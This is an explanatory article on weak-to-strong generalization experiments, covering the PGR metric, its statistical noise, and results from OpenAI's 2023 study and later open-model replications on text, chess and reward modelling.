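# What Happens When the Smallest Language Models Supervise Much Larger Ones

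## How a small model supervises a large one, and what counts as a collapse

Weak-to-strong generalization is the effect in which a large language model, trained on answers from a smaller and less accurate model, often ends up more accurate than the smaller one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and introduced most of the vocabulary that later papers use. Developers steer today's models partly by asking people to rate what the models produce. But if a model far more capable than its raters writes a million lines of intricate code, the raters may have no idea whether the code is safe to run. That situation is hard to study directly, so the team, who worked at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the more capable system.

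OpenAI's 2023 experiments on text classification, chess and reward modelling used supervisors with as little as roughly a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and open replications have used a model with only 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Whether the gain persists with supervisors this small depends partly on the measure, because the standard score and plain accuracy can rank the same two results in opposite orders. The word "collapse" can also describe at least three different outcomes.

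### The experiment, step by step

Most of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, which Burns and colleagues made by converting 22 public datasets. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. An item's true label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They balanced the two labels so that random guessing scores 50% on the test.

1. Split the labelled data in half, keeping items that share a question or a passage in the same half.
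2. Finetune a small pretrained model on the first half with the true labels. (Finetuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower task.) This gives the *weak supervisor*.
3. Run the weak supervisor over the second half and record its predictions.
4. Finetune a large pretrained model on the second half, with those predictions in place of the true labels. This gives the *strong student*.
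5. Finetune a fresh copy of the same large model on true labels. This gives the *strong ceiling*.
6. Score all three models against the true labels of a separate test set.

The first step splits the data so that the supervisor doesn't label the items it was trained on. Otherwise, it could return true labels it had memorised, and the student would learn from much better labels than the supervisor can normally give.

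The predictions in step 3 are usually *soft labels*, meaning probabilities. A supervisor might assign 0.95 to one candidate answer and 0.55 to another. Rounding turns both into a *hard label* of 1, which hides that the supervisor was nearly guessing on the second.

Other groups vary the details but keep the same basic procedure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still describes in nearly the same words. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, used three sets of 4,000 items: one with true labels, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses the same three-way split. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, added a fourth set to decide when to stop training the student. This set also has the supervisor's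 labels, because using true labels to choose the stopping point would let them influence the student's training.

Two of the tasks have a slightly different format. In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two responses to the same request a person preferred. It scores each response, and a squashing function turns the difference between the scores into a probability. In chess, the model names the best move in a puzzle. The label is a single move with no probability attached, and blind guessing scores far below 50%.

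It isn't obvious that step 4 should ever produce a student better than its supervisor. The usual training objective is cross-entropy. If the supervisor puts probability q on "yes" and the student puts probability p on it, the student's loss on that item is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. The objective therefore pushes the student to copy the supervisor, mistakes included, and with unlimited data Burns and colleagues would expect *naive finetuning* (cross-entropy on the weak labels, with no correction) to end in perfect imitation. Any gain comes from the student's failure to do quite what the objective asks. Their explanation is that pretraining has already given the large model a good grasp of the task, and the weak labels only need to point it there. EleutherAI gives this a Bayesian gloss: the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics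 than for the truth, but the student starts out with a higher prior on the truth.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard score is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The denominator is the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling, and PGR is the fraction of that gap the student closes. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1, or 100%, when it matches the ceiling.

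The score can fall outside that range. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative PGR, and one that beats the ceiling gets more than 1. In the reward-model experiments of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, students trained with a method called ANCHOR averaged 0.11 points above the ceiling when tested on the kind of data they had trained on. PGR remains a common measure of success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to grade AI agents that Anthropic had set to work on the problem.

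The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the PGR behaves. The last column shows how much sampling noise in the student's accuracy on a 1,000-item test would move the PGR if the supervisor's and ceiling's accuracies were known exactly.

| Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR | Student | Absolute gain | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 92% | 25% | 62% | 10 points | about 4 points |
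| 80% | 92% | 50% | 86% | 6 points | about 9 points |
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 61% | 1 point | about 15 points |

The gap in the top row is 40 points, so recovering a quarter of it yields 10 points. The gap in the middle row is only 12 points, so recovering half of it yields 6. The 80% supervisor therefore produced twice the PGR of the 52% supervisor but a smaller gain in accuracy.

The same reversal appears in real data. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer vision models. The student with the lower ceiling (63.7%) reached 60.7%, a gain of 4.1 points and a PGR of 57.8%. The student with the higher ceiling (74.9%) reached 64.2%, a larger gain of 7.6 points but a lower PGR of 41.5%.

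PGR tends to understate the improvement when the supervisor is very weak. If the supervisor is close to guessing and the ceiling is good, the gap between them is wide, so even a low PGR can mean a large gain in accuracy. With a fairly accurate supervisor the gap is narrow, and a high PGR may mean a gain of only a couple of points. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines PGR but reports test accuracy instead, to give a more detailed picture. It seems better to report the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies, because readers can compute the PGR from them but not the reverse.

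Absolute gain doesn't show whether the student is more accurate than the same large model without training on weak labels. A student can beat its supervisor by ten points and still be less accurate than that untrained model. The large model's accuracy from a prompt alone, with no training on weak labels, is called the *zero-shot baseline*. If that baseline is, say, 80%, the student at 62% in the top row has become less accurate through training.

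### A student that recovers almost none of the gap

Collapse most often means a PGR near zero. The student ends up about as accurate as the supervisor, well below the large model's ceiling.

Imitation is the obvious cause, and *student-supervisor agreement*, the share of test items on which the two models give the same answer, measures it directly. At 100% agreement, their accuracies are identical and the PGR is 0. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the student's gain over the supervisor is the share of items where only the student is right minus the share where only the supervisor is right. A student that agrees with its supervisor on 95% of items therefore cannot gain more than 5 percentage points, however capable the large model is.

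A student can also have a PGR of zero while often disagreeing with its supervisor, which is a different problem from copying it. If the two disagree on a third of the items and each is right on half of those, the student is no more accurate than the supervisor, so its PGR is the same as a perfect copy's.

### A gain too small to measure

The 1-point gain in the bottom row of the table may be noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a student at 61% on 1,000 items, this is about 1.5 points, so the gain is smaller than the standard error of just one of the two accuracies being compared.

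Comparing the two models requires the standard error of the difference between their accuracies, which is smaller when both answer the same items. If they had taken separate tests of 1,000 items each, it would be about 2.2 points. On a shared test, some items are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and this shared variation cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single model's accuracy, which here is about 1.5 points.

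A student and its supervisor may well be more alike than two arbitrary models, which would reduce the standard error further. If they disagree on only 10% of the items, Miller's formula for paired scores gives a standard error of about 1 point. The 1-point gain is then only one standard error, which chance could easily produce. If the standard error is 1.5 points on 1,000 items, a test would need roughly 9,000 items for a 1-point gain to clear the usual 95% threshold.

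Few of these experiments test on that many. With the 4,000 test items that Yao and colleagues used, a model around 60% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Their error bars instead show the spread across three training runs, which reflects chance variation in training. Every run uses the same test items, and Wang points out that such reruns entirely miss the noise from the choice of questions. Short error bars across seeds therefore don't show whether a small gain is real. Wen and colleagues had the same problem at a much larger scale. When they applied one of their agents' methods to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the held-out score improved by 0.5 points, which they judged to be within the noise.

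The bottom row of the table is compatible with a true gain of either 3 points or zero, so a result like this doesn't show that the gain has vanished.

PGR makes the noise harder to see because dividing by the gap enlarges the error. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a student supervised by Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of 0.775 with an uncertainty of 0.009. Expressed as a PGR, the same result is 0.421 with an uncertainty of 0.042, which is almost five times as large because the gap was about 21 points.

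PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. If the supervisor scores 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 50%. But one standard error on 1,000 items is about 1 point, and a change of that size in the student's score could move the PGR to 0 or 100%. The ceiling is also a measurement. If it were measured at 89%, the PGR would be 100%, and at 88% the formula would divide by zero.

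This is a problem when averaging PGR over many tasks, because one task with a tiny gap can dominate the average. EleutherAI left out four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the supervisor beats the ceiling, and its results table has dashes in place of some scores. Burns and colleagues took the median across their text tasks, which limits the effect of a few extreme values.

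### A student that gives one answer to everything

In the third outcome, the student answers "yes" to every item or "no" to every item. On a balanced test, it scores exactly 50%.

PGR is a poor way to detect a constant student when the supervisor is very weak. With a supervisor at 52% and a ceiling at 92%, the constant student's PGR is −2/40, or −5%, while a student that copied the supervisor perfectly would get 0%. On 1,000 items those scores are about one standard error apart, even though the copying student has learned everything the supervisor could teach and the constant student ignores its input. With a supervisor at 80% and the same ceiling, the failure would be obvious because the constant student's PGR would be −250%.

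Agreement between supervisor and student doesn't reliably separate the two cases either. A supervisor that labels 96% of items "yes" will agree 96% of the time with a student that always answers "yes". The simplest check, counting how often the student gives each answer, does separate them.

Whether a student counts as collapsed can also depend on the metric. Accuracy depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no", normally a probability of 0.5. EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC instead, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. Suppose half the items are "yes", and a student gives every item a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, with the true "yes" items mostly near the top. Its accuracy is 50% because it answers "yes" to everything, but its ROC AUC may be high, and raising the threshold would improve its accuracy.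 A student that gives every item the same probability also has an ROC AUC of 0.5, and changing the threshold can't improve its accuracy.

### Small supervisors and near-chance supervisors

These calculations depend on the supervisor's accuracy, not its size. A *near-chance supervisor* is a model of any size whose accuracy is barely above guessing. A small model need not be one, because step 2 of the experiment trains it on true labels, which is enough for some tasks. Tiny models can score above 90% on some preference data, while a much larger model can score near 50% on a task it can't do.

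Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, to supervise the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base. They chose this supervisor partly because it beat random guessing on all their tasks but still performed substantially worse than the larger model. Their results are therefore evidence about small supervisors, but provide little evidence about supervisors that are close to guessing.

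If a student trained on a tiny supervisor's labels gains nothing, the supervisor's size alone explains little. The supervisor may have been near chance, so that its labels carried almost no information, or it may have been so accurate that the student had no room to improve.

### "GPT-2-level" models and GPT-2

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, describes a "GPT-2-level" model supervising GPT-4. The label indicates roughly how capable the small model is, and does not mean that it was GPT-2 itself, which OpenAI released in 2019. The supervisors in those experiments came from a private series of models of many sizes, built with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset. Burns and colleagues state in a footnote that the series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

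Ecoffet, Joglekar and colleagues use the real GPT-2 in *Weak-to-strong generalization*, the code repository OpenAI released for other researchers. They give an example command in which GPT-2 Medium supervises GPT-2 Large. They warn that the settings differ from the paper's, and say the results are qualitatively similar when the size gap is large and the experiment is run with several seeds. The example has neither a large gap nor several seeds. It also tests on 100 items, where the standard error for a model near 50% is about 5 points, so it is useful for little more than checking that the code runs. Yao and colleagues used all four sizes of the real GPT-2, along with models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

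Whether the supervisor and student share pretraining data could affect the results. OpenAI's models were pretrained on the same data, as were the models within the Pythia family, but EleutherAI paired a Qwen supervisor with a Llama student, which come from different companies. Models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and a student is unlikely to correct a supervisor's mistake that it would have made itself.

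Model sizes are hard to compare across the two kinds of study because OpenAI has not published the parameter counts of its series. EleutherAI made a rough conversion by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, a model with half a billion parameters uses about one sixteen-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, which puts it at or just below the bottom of the range OpenAI tested. Pythia-70M would be well below that range.

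## OpenAI's 2023 experiments on text classification, chess and reward modelling

The largest student in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments was GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. The largest supervisors had about a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and roughly a million times as much as the smallest supervisors. With naive finetuning, students outperformed their supervisors (positive PGR) for almost every pair of models on all three tasks. Under the smallest supervisors, students recovered roughly a quarter of the gap on text classification, about a tenth in reward modelling, and almost none on chess.

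### How the three tasks differ in design

The 22 text datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other kinds of question. A language model's last layer normally scores every token in its vocabulary. To make a classifier, Burns and colleagues replaced that layer with a two-output layer whose starting weights were the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Students trained on soft labels for two epochs (passes over the data). The team decided when to stop training by comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's labels on held-out items. They tuned the training settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, not on GPT-4.

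The chess puzzles come from Lichess, a chess website. The model is given the list of moves that led to a position and writes the next one, for example "Qxc1+" (queen takes on c1 with check). Some puzzles have solutions several moves long, but only the first move counts. Each supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 by *greedy decoding*, which means outputting the move it rates most likely. Students trained on those moves for five epochs with no early stopping. The test set had 5,000 puzzles.

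For reward modelling, the team used a private dataset of human comparisons between pairs of responses, used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each model had a single output, a score for one response, so the team ran it once on each response in a pair. The difference between the supervisor's two scores gave a probability, which served as a soft label, as in the text tasks. Students trained for one epoch, again without early stopping.

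| | Text classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | every legal move | 2 |
| Weak label | probability | one move | probability |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | yes, on weak labels | no | no |
| PGR across the widest gaps | above 20% | close to 0 | roughly 10% |
| PGR as the student grows | rises | falls | changes little |
| PGR across small gaps | positive, rises with supervisor size | can exceed 40% | almost never above 20% |

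### Text classification keeps part of the gain

Burns and colleagues give different figures for the text tasks. They report in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it, but in their results the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student is about 25%. An appendix gives an average of around 20% for naive finetuning on the ordinary text tasks.

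The paper gives "about half" for a GPT-2-level supervisor and "about 25%" for the smallest supervisor, but these seem to be the same model. It also reports a figure of nearly 80% for training with the auxiliary confidence loss (an added term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions), and attributes it to a GPT-2-level supervisor in one place and to the smallest supervisor in another. If they are the same model, the first two figures conflict, and the paper doesn't explain why. For the smallest supervisor, 25% seems the better number to use, because the paper names the pair of models and the statistic behind it. "About half" fits better with the paper's broader result that PGR is often above 50% for the largest students when supervisors of all sizes are counted.

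In the announcement, Burns and colleagues made the stronger claim that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities". That claim depends on using the confidence loss and does not apply to naive finetuning.

Even 25% is a real gain, but the trend is more informative. PGR on text rose with student size. The ceiling also rises with student size, so PGR would have fallen if the students' accuracy had stayed the same. Larger students' accuracy therefore rose by more than was needed to keep PGR constant, although the labels were no better.

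But the median doesn't show how much results vary between datasets. If the median PGR over 22 datasets is 25%, about half of the datasets could be anywhere below that, including at zero. Burns and colleagues plot each dataset in its own panel, and the accuracy scales differ widely. One runs from 84% to 98% and another from 80% to 90%. Several others start at 50%, and one of those stops at 70%.

On the two datasets plotted on the highest scales, even the smallest models score 80% or more, so they aren't weak supervisors, and the gap between them and the ceiling is at most 14 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. On datasets where the axis starts at 50%, the smallest supervisors may be close to guessing, and the gap can be several times as wide. The median combines both situations, so it doesn't estimate what happens with a near-chance supervisor. On some datasets, the ceiling eventually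 drops as the model grows, which leaves the largest students less to recover.

The team hid the dataset names for confidentiality and numbered the panels in a random order, so readers can't check whether, say, the gain persists on the sentiment datasets but not on the ethics ones.

On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues also tried prompting the models without any weak labels, using instructions such as to answer 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest. They then added five examples with the weak supervisor's labels to the prompt. For the largest students, this worked about as well as naive finetuning on the full set of weak labels, or better. The largest models therefore needed very little instruction on these tasks, which probably explains some of the gain on text.

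A student with low accuracy after training on weak labels may still represent the right answer internally. On a subset of the text datasets, the team froze each large model and used true labels to train a linear classifier on its internal activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% on a model first finetuned on weak labels, noticeably better than that finetuned model's own answers. Full finetuning on true labels gave 82%. Because the classifier needs true labels, it is a diagnostic tool rather than a way to train without them. But the result indicates that weak labels can make the right answer easier to extract from a model that still often gives the wrong one.

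### Chess loses nearly all of it

With the smallest supervisors, PGR on chess was close to zero. Students with far more compute solved about as many puzzles as much smaller students trained on the same labels.

Noise can't explain this. On 5,000 puzzles, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.7 points. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 40 points, that error would equal less than 2 points of PGR, while recovering 25% of the gap, as on text, would raise accuracy by 10 points, which would be easy to see.

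PGR rose substantially with supervisor size and could exceed 40% when the student was only somewhat larger than the supervisor. For a given supervisor, though, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on text it rose.

Part of that fall comes from how PGR is calculated, because a higher ceiling lowers PGR even when the student's accuracy stays the same. If a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its students solve 22%, whatever their size, a student with a ceiling of 40% has a PGR of 10%, and a larger one with a ceiling of 70% has a PGR of 4%. Burns and colleagues suspect there may also be *inverse scaling*, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same task, because their accuracy curves bend downwards.

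On chess, as on the other tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, so they were not simply better at copying them. A student that disagrees with a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must be right, but in a chess puzzle it may choose another wrong move, so lower agreement there need not mean higher accuracy.

The most telling comparison on chess is with the same large model before any finetuning on puzzles. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard move notation, limited to players rated at least 1800 on Elo, the usual scale for chess strength. The puzzle prompts use the same format, so a pretrained model can attempt a puzzle by continuing the game. Burns and colleagues found that larger pretrained models do this more accurately.

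Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than this zero-shot baseline, and PGR doesn't show this. For those pairs, prompting the large model would have produced better chess moves than training it on the weak labels.

Another of the paper's experiments helps show whether the wrong labels did the damage or whether finetuning on any limited set of puzzles would have done the same. Lichess also gives puzzles Elo ratings, based on how people fare against them, and the team finetuned models on correct moves for easy puzzles only. Even with a cutoff as low as 800, the models did well on the full test set and beat the zero-shot baseline on average. On hard puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as the prompted model or slightly worse.

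So training on puzzles from a narrow range of difficulty can make a model worse at the hardest ones, but it doesn't lower average performance if the moves are correct. The supervisor's errors are therefore the likelier reason that some students did worse than the prompted model. The comparison isn't a perfect control, because a weak supervisor labels puzzles of every difficulty and is presumably right more often on the easy ones.

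### Reward modelling is poor even with larger supervisors

In reward modelling, students usually recovered roughly 10% of the performance gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when the supervisor was only a little smaller.

A larger supervisor largely fixed the problem in chess but not in reward modelling, where students did poorly even when the supervisor was fairly large. A tiny supervisor therefore can't be the main cause of the poor reward modelling results.

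The smallest supervisor, with a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, predicted human preferences clearly better than chance, which would give 50% accuracy. The accuracy axis in Burns and colleagues' plot runs only from 60% to 72%, and that range covers everything from the smallest supervisor to the best ceiling. The best models were therefore at most about 12 percentage points more accurate than the smallest.

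Recovering 10% of a 12-point range is a gain of about 1.2 points. By the reasoning in the previous section, it would take about 6,000 comparisons to tell a gain of that size from zero for a single pair of models. The gain was positive for nearly every pair, which is better evidence that it exists. This evidence is weaker if the model pairs share test comparisons, because an unusual set of comparisons could push many of the results in the same direction.

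Burns and colleagues acknowledged in the announcement that the confidence loss, which helped a lot on the text tasks, doesn't work on the ChatGPT preference data. This is another sign that reward modelling differs from the text tasks in more than difficulty.

### Possible reasons for the differences

Burns and colleagues did not claim to know why the results for text and reward modelling differed so much, and they left the question for future work. Differences between tasks are hard to explain because they changed many things at once between tasks. Text and reward modelling share two features, which rules out some explanations for that pair, but chess differs from text in almost every respect.

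Hard labels could well have hurt the chess students. If a supervisor gives 13% probability to a wrong move and 12% to the best one, greedy decoding records only the wrong move, whereas a soft label would have shown that the two were nearly level. Hard labels can't explain the weak results in reward modelling, where the labels were soft and the students still recovered only a tenth of the gap.

The number of possible answers can't explain reward modelling's poor result either, because reward modelling has two answers, like text classification. For chess, it isn't clear that having many answers should make learning harder, and the number matters less than whether the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor finds the best move 20% of the time in positions with 30 legal moves. If its errors are spread evenly over the other 29, each wrong move gets less than 3% of the labels,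 and across many similar positions the best move is still by far the most common label. A student could learn a lot from these labels, even though 80% of them are wrong. The labels would be much less useful if the supervisor kept falling for the same kind of tempting capture, because the most common label would then be a mistake.

A newer chess experiment shows that single-move labels don't have to erase the gain. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used Lichess puzzles and open models in *Trust Functions*. They mainly studied how to select good labels, but they also trained students on 50,000 randomly selected weak labels, which amounts to naive finetuning.

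| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |

The PGR column is computed from the three accuracies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a different score, Recovery, which uses the untrained student's accuracy in place of the supervisor's. Every untrained model scored 0% on chess, so the Recovery scores for the same two students are higher, at 95.5% and 70.3%.

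A supervisor that was wrong on 93% of the puzzles produced a student almost as good as one trained on true labels. This appears to be the opposite of what happened at OpenAI. One reason for caution is that the Qwen supervisor was weaker than its size required, since another copy of the same 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 14.9% accuracy when trained on true labels. If a model falls short for lack of training, its errors may be more scattered than those of a model that has reached the limit of its ability, and scattered errors are easier to average out. This is a guess, because the experiment doesn't separate the effects of lack of training and limited ability.

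The other reason is that the untrained models scored 0%, possibly because they didn't give their answers in the required form. If so, even wrong moves would have taught the student that form. OpenAI's students could already solve puzzles from a prompt, so weak labels could help them less and harm them more.

The OLMo2 results look more like OpenAI's. PGR was 67% when the 1-billion-parameter model supervised a fresh copy of itself, but 35% with the 7-billion student and 38% with the 13-billion one. Between the 1-billion and 13-billion students, accuracy rose only from 34.7% to 38.3%, while the ceiling rose from 37.7% to 54.5%. Since a PGR of 38% is still far from zero, hard labels and a long list of possible moves can't be enough on their own to eliminate the gain.

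If weak labels only elicit abilities a large model already has, the gain should be largest on tasks that appeared in its pretraining data. The text tasks fit this prediction. Burns and colleagues think GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions much like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets.

The chess results don't fit well with the idea that weak labels bring out what a model learned in pretraining. The pretraining data contained whole games in the same notation as the puzzles, and the zero-shot results show that the larger models had learned from them, yet training on weak labels failed to bring out that knowledge. The games record what people played, which is not always the best move, but that can't explain why some students did worse than the prompted model. Familiarity from pretraining isn't strictly necessary either, since the image models that AlexNet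 supervised recovered around half of the performance gap without having seen any class labels in pretraining.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Burns and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the reward modelling results. A pretrained model may know a lot about good and bad answers without prominently representing the comparison between two responses, so there is no obvious representation for weak labels to elicit. In support of this, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when they first trained the models on the text of the conversations without the ratings. This is the only explanation for the reward modelling results that has been tested directly, though the students remained far from the ceiling even after this step.

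**Noise in the true labels.** People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so the "true" labels in reward modelling are less reliable than those in a science quiz. It is tempting to blame the low PGR on this, but purely random noise in the test labels doesn't change PGR on a two-answer task. Suppose a fraction η of the test labels is flipped at random. A model with real accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

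η + (1 − 2η)a

The η disappears when one accuracy is subtracted from another, and the factor (1 − 2η) cancels because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the PGR fraction. If a quarter of the labels were flipped, real accuracies of 74%, 76% and 94% for supervisor, student and ceiling would be measured as 62%, 63% and 72%. The noise shrinks the student's gain over the supervisor from 2 points to 1, which makes it harder to measure, but PGR is 10% either way.

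Noise with a pattern, however, could explain why PGR was low at every supervisor size. Suppose the raters tended to prefer longer answers. The ceiling model would learn this preference directly from their labels, while the student would learn only as much of it as the supervisor had picked up. Part of the gap would then come from facts about these particular raters, which the student couldn't learn in pretraining and a weak supervisor couldn't elicit. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

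In chess, the true labels are cleaner but not perfect. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, to compare the dataset's answers with moves that their method selected as reliable but the dataset marked as wrong. Stockfish often rated the selected move higher. However, these cases made up less than 5% of the selected labels, far too few to flatten an accuracy curve.

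**Training procedure.** Only the text students had early stopping, which may have helped them a little. Over all pairs of models, stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised PGR on text by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping on the weak labels, so stopping on the weak labels was worth about 5 points. In reward modelling, stopping at the best point according to the true labels added only about 5 points. Early stopping might close a small part of the difference between the two tasks, but not most of it.

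The number of epochs is harder to rule out as a cause of the collapse in chess. The students saw each weak label five times, compared with twice in text classification and once in reward modelling, and more training on the same labels gives a student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues report no chess runs in which the students trained for fewer epochs, trained on the supervisor's probabilities for all legal moves, or answered yes or no to a single proposed move. Each of these runs would change only one feature of the chess task, so together they could show how much of the collapse comes from chess itself and how much from the way the team set it up.

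## Replications on text classification with GPT-2 and other small open models

In experiments with public models, the size of the gain has varied widely and depends a lot on the student. GPT-2-medium, trained on GPT-2's labels for a set of science questions, beat GPT-2 by half a percentage point. Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, learned the same task from GPT-2 labels of almost the same accuracy and beat GPT-2 by 13 points.

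### GPT-2 supervising GPT-2-medium

The smallest replication used the code that Burns and colleagues released, with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2-medium (355 million). A beginner's guide to running the code gives one accuracy for each model:

| Trained on | GPT-2 | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 65.0% | 69.9% |
| GPT-2's labels | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-2-medium's labels | not run | 68.9% |

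GPT-2-medium gained 0.5 points over its supervisor out of a possible 4.9, which is a PGR of about 10%.

The command in the guide doesn't specify a dataset, so the code would have used its default, SciQ, with ordinary cross-entropy, two epochs and a random seed of 0. SciQ has 1,000 test questions, so the gain is five questions. The standard error of each accuracy measurement is about 1.5 points, or roughly 30 points of PGR here. A true PGR of 0 or 40% would fit this result about equally well.

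The other runs suggest how much accuracy varies when nothing important changes. A fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on GPT-2's labels scored 0.2 points higher than the original, while GPT-2-medium lost one point in the same test. A student with three times the parameters, trained on the same GPT-2 labels, got only three more questions right than a second GPT-2 did. The code also adds some noise by training the ceiling model on one half of the data and the student on the other.

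Burns and colleagues warn in the code release about runs like this one, which has a threefold size gap and, apparently, one seed. The run also has no early stopping.

### The same supervisor with a much larger student

The baseline in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is naive finetuning with OpenAI's code and its default settings, so it is easy to compare with the GPT-2-medium run. The supervisor is again GPT-2, but the student is Qwen-14B. A second set of runs uses Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The tasks are SciQ, CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension), and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The gains and PGRs below come from the unrounded accuracies.

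| Task | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | GPT-2-medium | 65.0% | 65.5% | 69.9% | 0.5 | 10% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 | Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 13.2 | 46% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 4.3 | 45% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | Qwen-14B | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 4.8 | 21% |
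| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 2.2 | 21% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | Qwen-14B | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 1.0 | 4% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 1.9 | 18% |

GPT-2's two scores on SciQ differ by three questions, so the labels in the top two rows were about equally good. The gain grew from 0.5 to 13.2 points because the student changed. GPT-2's labels contained enough information for a large improvement, but GPT-2-medium couldn't use it.

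The table also gives little evidence that a tiny supervisor lowers PGR. Qwen-1.8B's labels were 19 points more accurate than GPT-2's on SciQ and 12 points more accurate on CosmosQA, yet PGR was nearly the same with either supervisor on both tasks. The larger supervisor still produced the more accurate student on SciQ, where Qwen-14B reached 88.1% with Qwen-1.8B's labels and 77.9% with GPT-2's.

On BoolQ, training on GPT-2's labels produced almost no gain, even though the supervisor's accuracy, the student and the ceiling were all close to those in the other two tasks.

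### Half-billion-parameter supervisors

EleutherAI tested many more datasets with a single pair of models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The team trained both for three epochs with LoRA, a finetuning method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

EleutherAI set aside four datasets, OpenBookQA (science questions) and three on ethics, on which every model had an ROC AUC above 0.999. Even the half-billion-parameter supervisor surprisingly ranked answers to science questions almost perfectly, though the way the items were written may have revealed the answers. The supervisor therefore wasn't weak on those tasks. PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets.

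If each student had an even chance of scoring above or below its supervisor, and the datasets were independent, the odds of getting 21 out of 21 by luck would be about one in two million. But the count reflects only the direction of the effect, so a dataset with a PGR of 2% counts as much as one with 60%. And because EleutherAI measured ROC AUC, a positive PGR doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy.

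EleutherAI's default training included the auxiliary confidence loss, so this also wasn't quite a test of naive finetuning. In a direct comparison, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided t-test on the differences gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = .079. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit was weak.

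The confidence loss looks better if we count only wins, since 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test also account for the size of each difference, so the confidence loss probably won by small margins and lost by larger ones. Because the two methods performed so similarly, plain cross-entropy would probably have produced a gain on most of the datasets too.

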